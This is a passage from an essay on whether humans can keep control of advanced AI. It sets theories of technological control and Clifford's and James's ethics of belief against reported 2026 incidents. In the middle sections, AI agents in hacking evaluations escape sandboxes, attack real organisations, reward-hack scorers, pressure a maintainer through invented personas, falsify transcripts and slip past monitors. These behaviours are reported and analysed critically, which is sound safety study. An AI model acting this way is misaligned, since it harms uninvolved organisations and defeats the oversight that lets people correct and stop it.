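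Because better forecasts would rarely be available in time, Collingridge wanted decision-makers to choose technologies they could correct later and to limit the harm from mistakes. The Asilomar rules were consistent with this advice, since relaxing a rule is easier than recalling an organism. The advice is of little help when the first serious mistake might be irreversible, which is the case the single-attempt argument is about.

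People may also stop wanting to make the correction. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner called this "reverse adaptation", meaning that people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. His 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* gives a good example, California's mechanical tomato harvester. The machine was too rough for ordinary tomatoes, so plant breeders developed tougher, less tasty varieties. It was also so expensive that only large farms could use it, and the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner saw no plot behind these changes, which came from university researchers and large growers each pursuing a sensible improvement.

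The growers who remained wanted tomatoes that the machine could pick, and they got them. This is a small, real example of technology changing people's goals while they keep achieving them. It doesn't show that people can't resist such changes, since growers elsewhere still sell soft tomatoes to people who will pay for them.

### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, thought that even careful operators with fixed goals would fail to control some systems. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) begins with the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, where the main feedwater pumps stopped in March 1979. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had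 too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Each of these failures was minor and fairly ordinary. Perrow blamed two properties of the whole system. It was complex, so its parts could affect each other in ways nobody had foreseen or could see at the time, and tightly coupled, so one failure led quickly to the next with little chance to intervene. He called accidents in such systems normal because he thought them inevitable in the long run, however rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds parts that can interact. He did not think a better organisation could solve the problem either, because complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, whereas tight coupling requires them to follow orders exactly, and he thought no organisation could do both. He concluded that people should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

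Researchers at Berkeley disagreed with Perrow after studying organisations that have very few accidents in dangerous work. In 1987, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Crews launch and land jets in quick succession on a crowded deck, and many of the sailors are young and soon move on. In normal operation they follow strict procedures and a clear chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to stop a landing if he sees danger, without asking a superior. Perrow thought it impossible to combine strict central control with this freedom to act. The crews also train constantly, check each other's work and report their own errors.

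In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the evidence to favour the Berkeley researchers, but found a long series of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin triggered the wrong alarm there, which signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

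The Berkeley researchers and Perrow disagree less than they seem to. The researchers showed that good organisations can make accidents rare, and Perrow never claimed that accidents were frequent. A low accident rate is a success for aircraft carriers because the navy can survive an accident and learn from it, but a low rate may still be too high where a single accident would be irreversible.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

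None of these creations had a model of its operators or pursued goals of its own. The number Fermi calculated from his readings fell towards zero because of how neutrons multiply, and the neutrons could not have behaved differently at layer 54 to get the builders to continue to layer 57. This made his extrapolation sound. Extrapolating from tests of an AI system might not be, if the system can recognise a test and gains by passing it. Bacteria are somewhat closer to AI because they reproduce and evolve, and a weakened strain might regain its strength, but they can't plan an escape or persuade a technician to let them out.

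AI developers also lack a known quantity like k, with a critical value they can calculate in advance. Fermi used k to work out how far his pile was from the limit, but nobody can say how far today's AI is from a system that people could no longer stop.

Perrow's and Collingridge's arguments apply to AI more easily because they don't depend on the machine having aims. An AI agent with access to a company's email, payments and software is part of a complex and tightly coupled system even if it has no aims. The Berkeley researchers' answer applies less well because carrier crews learn from thousands of landings by much the same aircraft, whereas AI developers often replace their models within months.

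Having goals and a model of its operators could also make a machine easier to control than a reactor. At Three Mile Island, a misleading indicator light led operators to believe that an open valve was closed. An AI system that understood what its operators believed, and was aligned with them, could point out such a mistake.

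## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests that had nothing to do with those organisations. Unlike neutrons, these agents pursued goals and reasoned about the programs that would evaluate them. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have each published a first-hand account. All three were measuring how well agents can hack, so they ran the agents without some of the public versions' safeguards.

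In a typical exercise, an agent has to break into a target computer and retrieve a piece of secret data called the flag. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agent can affect outside it. A scoring program then checks whether the agent has passed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during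 the incident.

Agents that were stuck found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the most detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It counts about 1,200 agents that sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

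The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, but they expected the scorer to also check whether they had used the intended method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting their flags.

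This is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine applies here because OpenAI wanted to measure skill and the agents pursued a score. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, though some refused. One agent held back because it thought the next step was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

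METR's account is only partly independent. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript was so long that they had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, though they call these tools often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so the only public account of those events is OpenAI's.

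### Real targets in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

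The conditions differed from those at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. The filters that block hacking in the public versions were off, though the models had received their usual safety training.

Three of the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued the attack in all four runs after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped.

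In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after running experiments. Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted Mythos 5 from various points. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

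The internal research model had behaved best, but when Anthropic restarted it in the same way, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. The results for Opus 4.7 were somewhat better, because it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts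 and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

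Mistakes in the set-up explain part of this. In some runs, the agent wrongly believed that it could solve the task only by going outside the test. But agents also went outside the test in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive people or not to.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". Samuel also compared machines to genies in 1960, to deny that they have a will of their own. AISI thinks the agent did all this simply to complete its task, which is consistent with Samuel's view, but the absence of a will did little to help the maintainer.

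### How people found out

| Incident | Unauthorised activity began | The tester noticed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | 8 July | 19 July | A security alert about unusual activity |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April or later | 24 July | A review of old transcripts |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | General monitoring of network traffic |

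The testers acted quickly once they noticed. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour, Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and OpenAI began stopping runs on the day of the alert. Nobody lost control in the strict sense, because people could still stop the agents.

Stuart Russell uses the term more broadly. *‘Significant loss of control’*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes him as saying that agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI reports that they gained administrator access to one research cluster, which is still serious.

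In July, OpenAI was like Wiener's patient who gets no signal from his limbs. It had a working switch, but it did not know that it needed to use it until eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. In late May, one of its teams had already seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents could again exchange messages and reach the internet.

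OpenAI's alert came too late to end the attack on Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but does not know why. In Anthropic's case, by contrast, the two victims that the company could reach by the end of July had noticed nothing.

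### The pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company also extended its monitoring. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

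Anthropic paused outside partners' tests of unreleased models' hacking skills, and for several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. It had corrected its training before any of this became public. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on one model in February after noticing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze its collection of training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. The company admits that it had been adding tasks faster than it could check them, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

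OpenAI had to stop again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company halted training hours after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions while searching government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to another event, a research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and reports that a kill switch failed. OpenAI said it contained the incident, which is possible even if the kill switch failed, since there is usually more than one way to stop a program.

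OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had first had teams of agents try to break out of its new defences, and it repaired the several unknown flaws they found. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review they had done earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

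### Watching the reasoning

A modern model usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts, and developers use other programs to check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had by then used what it knew of the incident to improve its monitors, so a new kind of trouble might be harder to recognise.

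Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in tests. Another kind, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. This is a small, real example of the blind spot that an overseer and the system it oversees may share.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR checked transcripts for falsification and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, on a small scale. The agents did this to deceive the scorer, but it would also have misled anyone reading the transcript. Developers can also make the records less reliable. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, which may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

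### Three readings

These events may have been ordinary security mistakes. If so, the same models should behave well in a properly secured setting, and the incidents should become rare once developers fix those mistakes. The events may instead be early signs of a general limit on control, in which case more capable models should find a way around each fix, and monitoring should fall further behind. Or they may show correction working while systems are still weak enough for people to survive the failures. In that case, developers should be able to trace failures to their causes, and later models should do better on the same tests.

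The setting matters a great deal. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. Anthropic says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. This evidence supports both the security reading and the view that correction works.

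But mistakes in the setup explain only how the agents could do harm, not why Mythos 5 kept attacking as the evidence of real harm grew. The Hugging Face incident also involved more than an obvious security lapse, since OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about.

Some of the misbehaviour happened outside hacking exercises. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model trying to speed up the training of a small language model. It had orders to report its results only within the company, but it bypassed restrictions and posted them in a public repository, following the benchmark's public instructions. Anthropic thinks that what its models did is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to attack anything. That may be right about attacks, but models seem to exceed their instructions in other kinds of work too.

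The best evidence that developers can find a cause comes from an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that models can pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. So rewarding cheating can produce this kind of conduct, and removing such tasks should reduce it. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether a developer's planned remedies would reliably address the causes, and so far nobody can say that they would.

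Safety measures may also have side effects. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist hidden malicious instructions.

The most important test of whether these failures reflect a general limit on control or can be corrected is whether newer models behave better. Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI differs on this. In a simulated version of its incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI said that its earlier systems tended to stop when they met a restriction, whereas the model that posted its results in public kept looking for a way around it. More capable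 models therefore don't always behave worse, but they can be more persistent, and the same defect then does more damage.

Incident counts are much less useful. *Hindustan Times*, citing the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, gives an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI* (2026), a Russian news item on andreyex.ru, reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges at least 80 episodes of lost control. The three figures count different things, and any of them can rise because people use more agents or look harder for incidents.

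The conditions of a test can also make its result look more alarming than it is. The research firm Trajectory Labs says that in October about 40 agents it was running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI for confidential data. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that the firm had deliberately given them an impossible task and ordered them never to give up. Given those instructions, their persistence is hardly surprising. It is more worrying that some of them found their way back to the real site after the researchers had moved the experiment to a copy.

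The record of 2026 fits the third reading best. People found the failures, stopped the agents, identified at least one cause and got better results from some later models. September's escape, after two months of repairs, was a setback, but the research model gained only limited internet access. However, there could still be a general limit that today's systems have not reached. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) quotes Amodei's September warning that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this kind could take over the entire internet. If by late 2027, after that period has ended, more capable agents are still causing only incidents that people can contain, the case for correction will be much stronger.

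Until then, much depends on Anthropic's result, a fall from 80% to 30%, which has a weakness that Fermi's measurements did not have. Whenever the newer models took a harmful action, they had first written, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Nobody knows how often they would take such actions on the real internet.

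## When an assumption of control is faith and when it is reasonable belief

Developers who keep building while such questions are open have to assume something about the answers, and the most convenient assumption is that people will work out how to control powerful systems before they need to. Whether anyone is entitled to assume this is a question in the ethics of belief, a field named after an 1877 essay by the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford. Clifford had survived a shipwreck, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010).

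### Clifford's shipowner

Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief*, describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was not very well built and has often needed repairs. He suspects that it isn't seaworthy and considers an expensive overhaul, but then talks himself out of his doubts. He tells himself that the ship has always come home before, that Providence will surely protect so many families, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

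Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he acquired that belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford says the owner's guilt would be reduced "not one jot" if the ship had arrived safely and made many more voyages, because he would have escaped being found out but would still have had no right to his belief.

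The shipowner is equally guilty whether or not the ship sinks, because he could act only on what he knew when it left, and that was the same either way. If he had paid for a thorough overhaul and a freak wave had then sunk the ship, he would not have been guilty. A developer who builds a superintelligence with no better grounds than optimism is therefore at fault even if it turns out to be harmless.

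The best argument Clifford's shipowner has for trusting his ship is that she had survived many voyages. Those voyages are real evidence, but each one also wore her out, making her less like the ship that had made the early crossings. Clifford says we may believe something beyond our experience only if we infer it by assuming that the unknown is like the known. His example is the belief that the sun contains hydrogen. Experiments on earth had shown that hydrogen produces certain bright lines in a spectroscope, and the instrument measures light the same way wherever it comes from. A developer who infers from today's models that people will be able to stop far more capable ones needs a comparable reason to think the two are alike.

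### How far the comparison is fair

Like the shipowner, a developer profits from going ahead and loses money by delaying, while many of the people at risk have not agreed to the risk and cannot inspect the system. Amodei and Altman publish their doubts, so they are harder to accuse of self-deception than the shipowner, who hid his even from himself. But publishing doubts doesn't make their systems any safer. If the shipowner had announced that his ship might sink and then sent it out anyway, he would have been more honest, but he would still have been almost as guilty.

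The OpenAI staff who restarted its tests in July had missed the meaning of a warning, whereas Clifford's shipowner understood his and put it out of his mind. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused work and paid for repairs afterwards, the kind of expense the shipowner avoided. Developers would share everyone else's fate if they lost control of a superintelligence, while he stayed ashore. That shared risk is a reason to think developers are sincere, but the shipowner was sincere too, and his belief was still unjustified.

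Another difference counts against the developer. A competent shipwright could have examined the ship, but nobody yet knows how to examine a superintelligence. The developer can't be blamed for skipping an inspection that doesn't exist, but the lack of one means the developer has even less reason to believe the system can be controlled than the owner had to believe his ship was sound.

The owner's belief was also about a hull that already existed. Someone who assumes that control will be worked out in time is more like an owner who sails with a leak and a crew of carpenters, expecting them to mend it before the first storm. This can be reasonable if he knows roughly how long the repair will take and when to expect storms, but AI developers don't know even roughly how long control will take to work out or when they will need it.

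### James's three conditions

The American philosopher William James thought Clifford too strict. In *The Will to Believe*, a lecture published in 1896, he argues that people want to believe truths as well as avoid errors, and that someone who cared only about avoiding errors would do best to believe nothing. When evidence cannot settle a question, James thinks people may believe what they hope is true, provided the choice is live (each option seems possible to them), forced (they cannot avoid choosing) and momentous (the stakes are high).

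A choice is live if both answers seem real possibilities to the person choosing. The choice about AI is live, since informed people disagree about whether control is achievable.

James calls a choice momentous if the stakes are high, the opportunity is unique and the decision is irreversible, and trivial if any of the three is missing. His example of a momentous choice is an invitation to join Fridtjof Nansen's expedition to the North Pole. Building a superintelligence has much higher stakes and may be irreversible, but the opportunity is unique only if people who decline it now could not take it later. Even if the choice is momentous, James defends only a right to believe "at our own risk". Nansen's recruit risks his own life, but a developer also risks the lives of people who never chose to take part, which James's argument does not justify.

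A choice is forced if it can't be avoided. Going out with or without an umbrella is not a forced choice, because one can stay at home. Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, a commentary on William James's essay, points out that "do X now or don't do X now" is always forced, since declining amounts to choosing not to do X. The choice to build AI now is forced in that sense, but so are trivial choices, such as whether to buy a hat now. It matters more whether someone who declines today can still accept later. James describes a suitor who hesitates indefinitely because he isn't sure that the woman will prove an angel, and so loses her. A suitor who takes another month to get to know her runs a much smaller risk. A company with fast rivals may lose its place if it waits, but humanity as a whole has no rival, so its choice is much less forced, even if waiting has drawbacks.

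James also requires that evidence *cannot* settle the question, not just that it hasn't yet. He was thinking mainly of religion. Whether people can control a particular machine is a technical question, and experiments like Anthropic's with Mythos 5 can provide at least some of the evidence. James recommends keeping an open mind about facts of nature, because they do not depend on us and there is seldom any hurry. His argument for faith therefore gives little support to a developer who assumes that control will hold.

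### The climber's leap

James also thought that belief could sometimes help make itself true. Lee's *Self-Verifying Beliefs* reproduces James's best example, from another essay, "The Sentiment of Rationality". A climber in the Alps is trapped where the only escape is a terrible leap. He has never attempted anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he is confident, his feet are steady and he may succeed. If he has just read Clifford and thinks it sinful to act on an unverified assumption, he hesitates until he is exhausted, then jumps in despair and falls.

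Clifford could perhaps accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar case, in which a patient's belief that he will recover makes recovery more likely. It notes that his knowledge of this effect might count as evidence for the belief. The climber, too, may know that confident people jump better.

The climber's belief helps him because it affects how his own body performs. An AI system's behaviour depends on its weights, its instructions and the limits around it, so its builder's confidence can affect it only through what people do. That confidence may attract money and good researchers to work on control, but it may also lead a company to skip a test. The climber faces no such trade-off, because he has nothing to test and no other way down. If rescuers with a rope were an hour away, confidence would only increase his risk of dying, by making him less likely to wait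 for them.

Another of James's examples fits AI better. A few robbers can loot a train because each passenger expects to be shot before anyone else joins him in resisting. If the passengers trusted one another to rise together, nobody would try to rob trains. Rival developers may be in the same position, each willing to slow down only if it expects the others to. Faith could help them because the outcome depends on what they expect of each other. But it would be faith in their ability to restrain themselves rather than in their ability to control whatever they build.

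### Belief, acceptance, hope and resolve

For James, willingness to act irrevocably on an idea is in practice the same as believing it. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen separated the two. Alston quotes Cohen's definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one considers it. To accept something is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not one feels that it is true. People can simply decide to accept something, but not to believe it. In Alston's example, the captain of a football defence isn't sure that the other side will run up the middle, but he has to position his players, so he uses that as his premise.

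The philosopher Michael Bratman stressed that acceptance depends on context. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent, but not when a friend asks her over dinner. Someone who expects a new house to cost between £300,000 and £400,000 may sensibly accept the higher figure when working out whether he can afford it.

A researcher who thinks a method of control has a one-in-ten chance of working can likewise accept, while she designs her experiments, that some version of it will work. Even Clifford thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities too weak to justify belief, because acting on them is how people get the evidence that may justify belief later.

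*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) makes a similar case with numbers. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates defends searching for knowledge although he cannot prove that anyone will find it. A failed search wastes only the effort of looking, so if knowledge is worth 1,000 times as much as that effort, the search is worthwhile even when the chance of success is only about one in 1,000.

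Hope requires even less than acceptance. A person only has to want something and not think it impossible. Resolve is a decision to make it happen. Both can keep a researcher working through years of failure, but neither is evidence that she will succeed. An engineer may hope that his bridge will stand and be resolved to make it stand, but neither is a reason to believe that it is safe to drive across.

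Releasing a powerful system requires a belief supported by the evidence. For a company deciding on a release, the cautious assumption is that its controls may fail, just as the cautious assumption about the house is the higher cost. A researcher can therefore assume in the laboratory that her method works and assume at the release meeting that it may not, without contradicting herself.

A premise that people use every day can easily start to feel true. Clifford warned that someone who even wishes to hold a belief cannot investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. James disagreed that investigators should be indifferent. He thought the most useful ones are eager for one answer but equally afraid of being deceived.

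Even before release, experiments that can hurt outsiders should meet the stricter standard rather than rely on a working assumption of control. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and OpenAI never intended to release one of the models involved.

### The cost of being wrong

How strong the evidence must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. The classic argument, from Rudner (1953) in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, is that no evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so whoever accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required, and whether anyone had consciously asked the question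 in that form. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk" (Henschen, *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*).

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose control will hold with probability p, and that going ahead brings a gain G if it holds and a loss L if it fails. Going ahead has a positive expected value only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that

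p > L / (G + L)

If the loss when control fails is as large as the gain when it holds, the probability that control holds must be above 50% for the expected gain to exceed the expected loss. If the loss is 1,000 times larger, that probability must be above about 99.9%.

How much evidence is enough also depends on whose losses count. Clifford's shipowner was insured, so he had little to lose by sending the ship out at almost any odds, whereas the passengers would have wanted near certainty that it was safe. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so if it considers only its own losses, it will require less evidence of control than the public should.

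Many scientists object that the consequences of a mistake have no bearing on whether a hypothesis is true, so values should play no part in deciding what to accept. Jeffrey makes a version of this objection using the example of a batch of polio vaccine. The evidence that the batch contains no active virus may be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis can't serve both the vet and the doctor, so Jeffrey argues that the scientist should give them the probability and let each decide.

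Rudner had already replied that stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis about the probability, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept those hypotheses either. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. For example, it doesn't fit textbooks, which state the laws of electrodynamics without attaching probabilities to them.

This dispute matters less for AI than it may seem, because both sides agree that anyone who acts must consider the consequences of being wrong. High stakes raise the probability of control that a developer needs before going ahead, but they don't change the probability its evidence supports. However great the benefits of AI or the harm from losing control, neither is evidence about whether people can control it. Jeffrey's view is also useful in practice, because a company that calls its system "safe enough"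 has already decided which losses to count and how heavily. If it published its estimate of the chance of failure, with the evidence, governments and the public could decide whether the risk is acceptable given what they themselves could lose.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed that when nobody can give a credible probability, we should choose the option with the least bad worst case. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic as a general rule, because it treats nature as an intelligent enemy who arranges the facts to hurt us. He conceded that extreme caution is sometimes right but had no account of when. It might be right when the danger is a machine that really could become an intelligent enemy.

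### Assuming that control is impossible

Pessimists should meet the same standards. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, Yampolskiy says that people have no idea whether control is possible, yet he also concludes that no version of human control over AI is achievable. If people have no idea, they are no more entitled to that conclusion than to its opposite. Yampolskiy gives arguments for it, but they are convincing only against perfect control.

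Clifford's second story applies to pessimists. On an island, agitators publicly accuse the followers of a religion of stealing children. A commission finds the accused innocent, on evidence the agitators could easily have obtained. Clifford says that even if a later inquiry had proved the accused guilty, the agitators would still have been wrong to believe it when they did. By the same reasoning, a catastrophe would not vindicate someone who had predicted it on bad grounds.

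However, the two assumptions carry different risks. Wrongly assuming that a system is uncontrollable, and so not building it, means giving up its benefits, perhaps for a long time, while wrongly assuming that it is controllable may lead to irreversible harm. If that harm would be much greater than the lost benefits, refusing to release a system requires less evidence than releasing it.

In research, assuming that control is impossible is more harmful than assuming it is possible, because it would end the work that might show the assumption to be false. Like James's despairing climber, researchers could even make their assumption true in practice. If everyone who might have found a method of control gave up, there would be no method when somebody else built the machine.

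### How to recognise faith

James used "faith" approvingly, but an assumption of control is faith in a less flattering sense if nobody can say exactly what it claims. "We will work it out in time" doesn't specify which systems it covers, what people will be able to make them do, or by when. By contrast, OpenAI assumed that the agents in its July tests had no internet access, which was specific enough for events to show that it was false.

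Another mark of faith is that no evidence could count against the assumption. Suppose someone regards a month without incidents as a sign that the safeguards work, and would have regarded an incident that people contained as a sign of the same thing. The laws of probability don't allow this. If C is the claim that control will hold, and I means that there is an incident this month, then

P(C) = P(C | I) × P(I) + P(C | no I) × P(no I)

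Current confidence in control should be an average, weighted by likelihood, of the confidence warranted after an incident and after a quiet month, so it is a mistake to let both outcomes raise it. If a contained incident would raise confidence, a quiet month should lower it slightly. A pessimist makes the same mistake in reverse by treating bad behaviour as proof that control is failing and good behaviour as proof that the machine is hiding its aims.

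An assumption of control is also faith when what people want to do determines what they conclude. The shipowner overcame his doubts just when taking them seriously would have cost him money. Asking a developer before a test which result would change its plans can help show whether it is doing the same. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence that developers respond to what they find, at least for a few weeks. The evidence would be stronger if a company named in advance a result that would make it abandon a valuable system, got that result, and abandoned the system.

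## What evidence would make the assumption reasonable

A long series of tests in which a system did nothing wrong is the most obvious evidence that people can control it, but it is weaker evidence than most people would guess.

### A clean record

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have just seen n passes want to know how large p could still be. By the usual convention they rule out any p that would have made their result less than 5% likely, so the largest value they have to allow for is given by

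(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. Taking logarithms therefore gives np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure give testers 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a million uses by customers would produce about 3,000 failures. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

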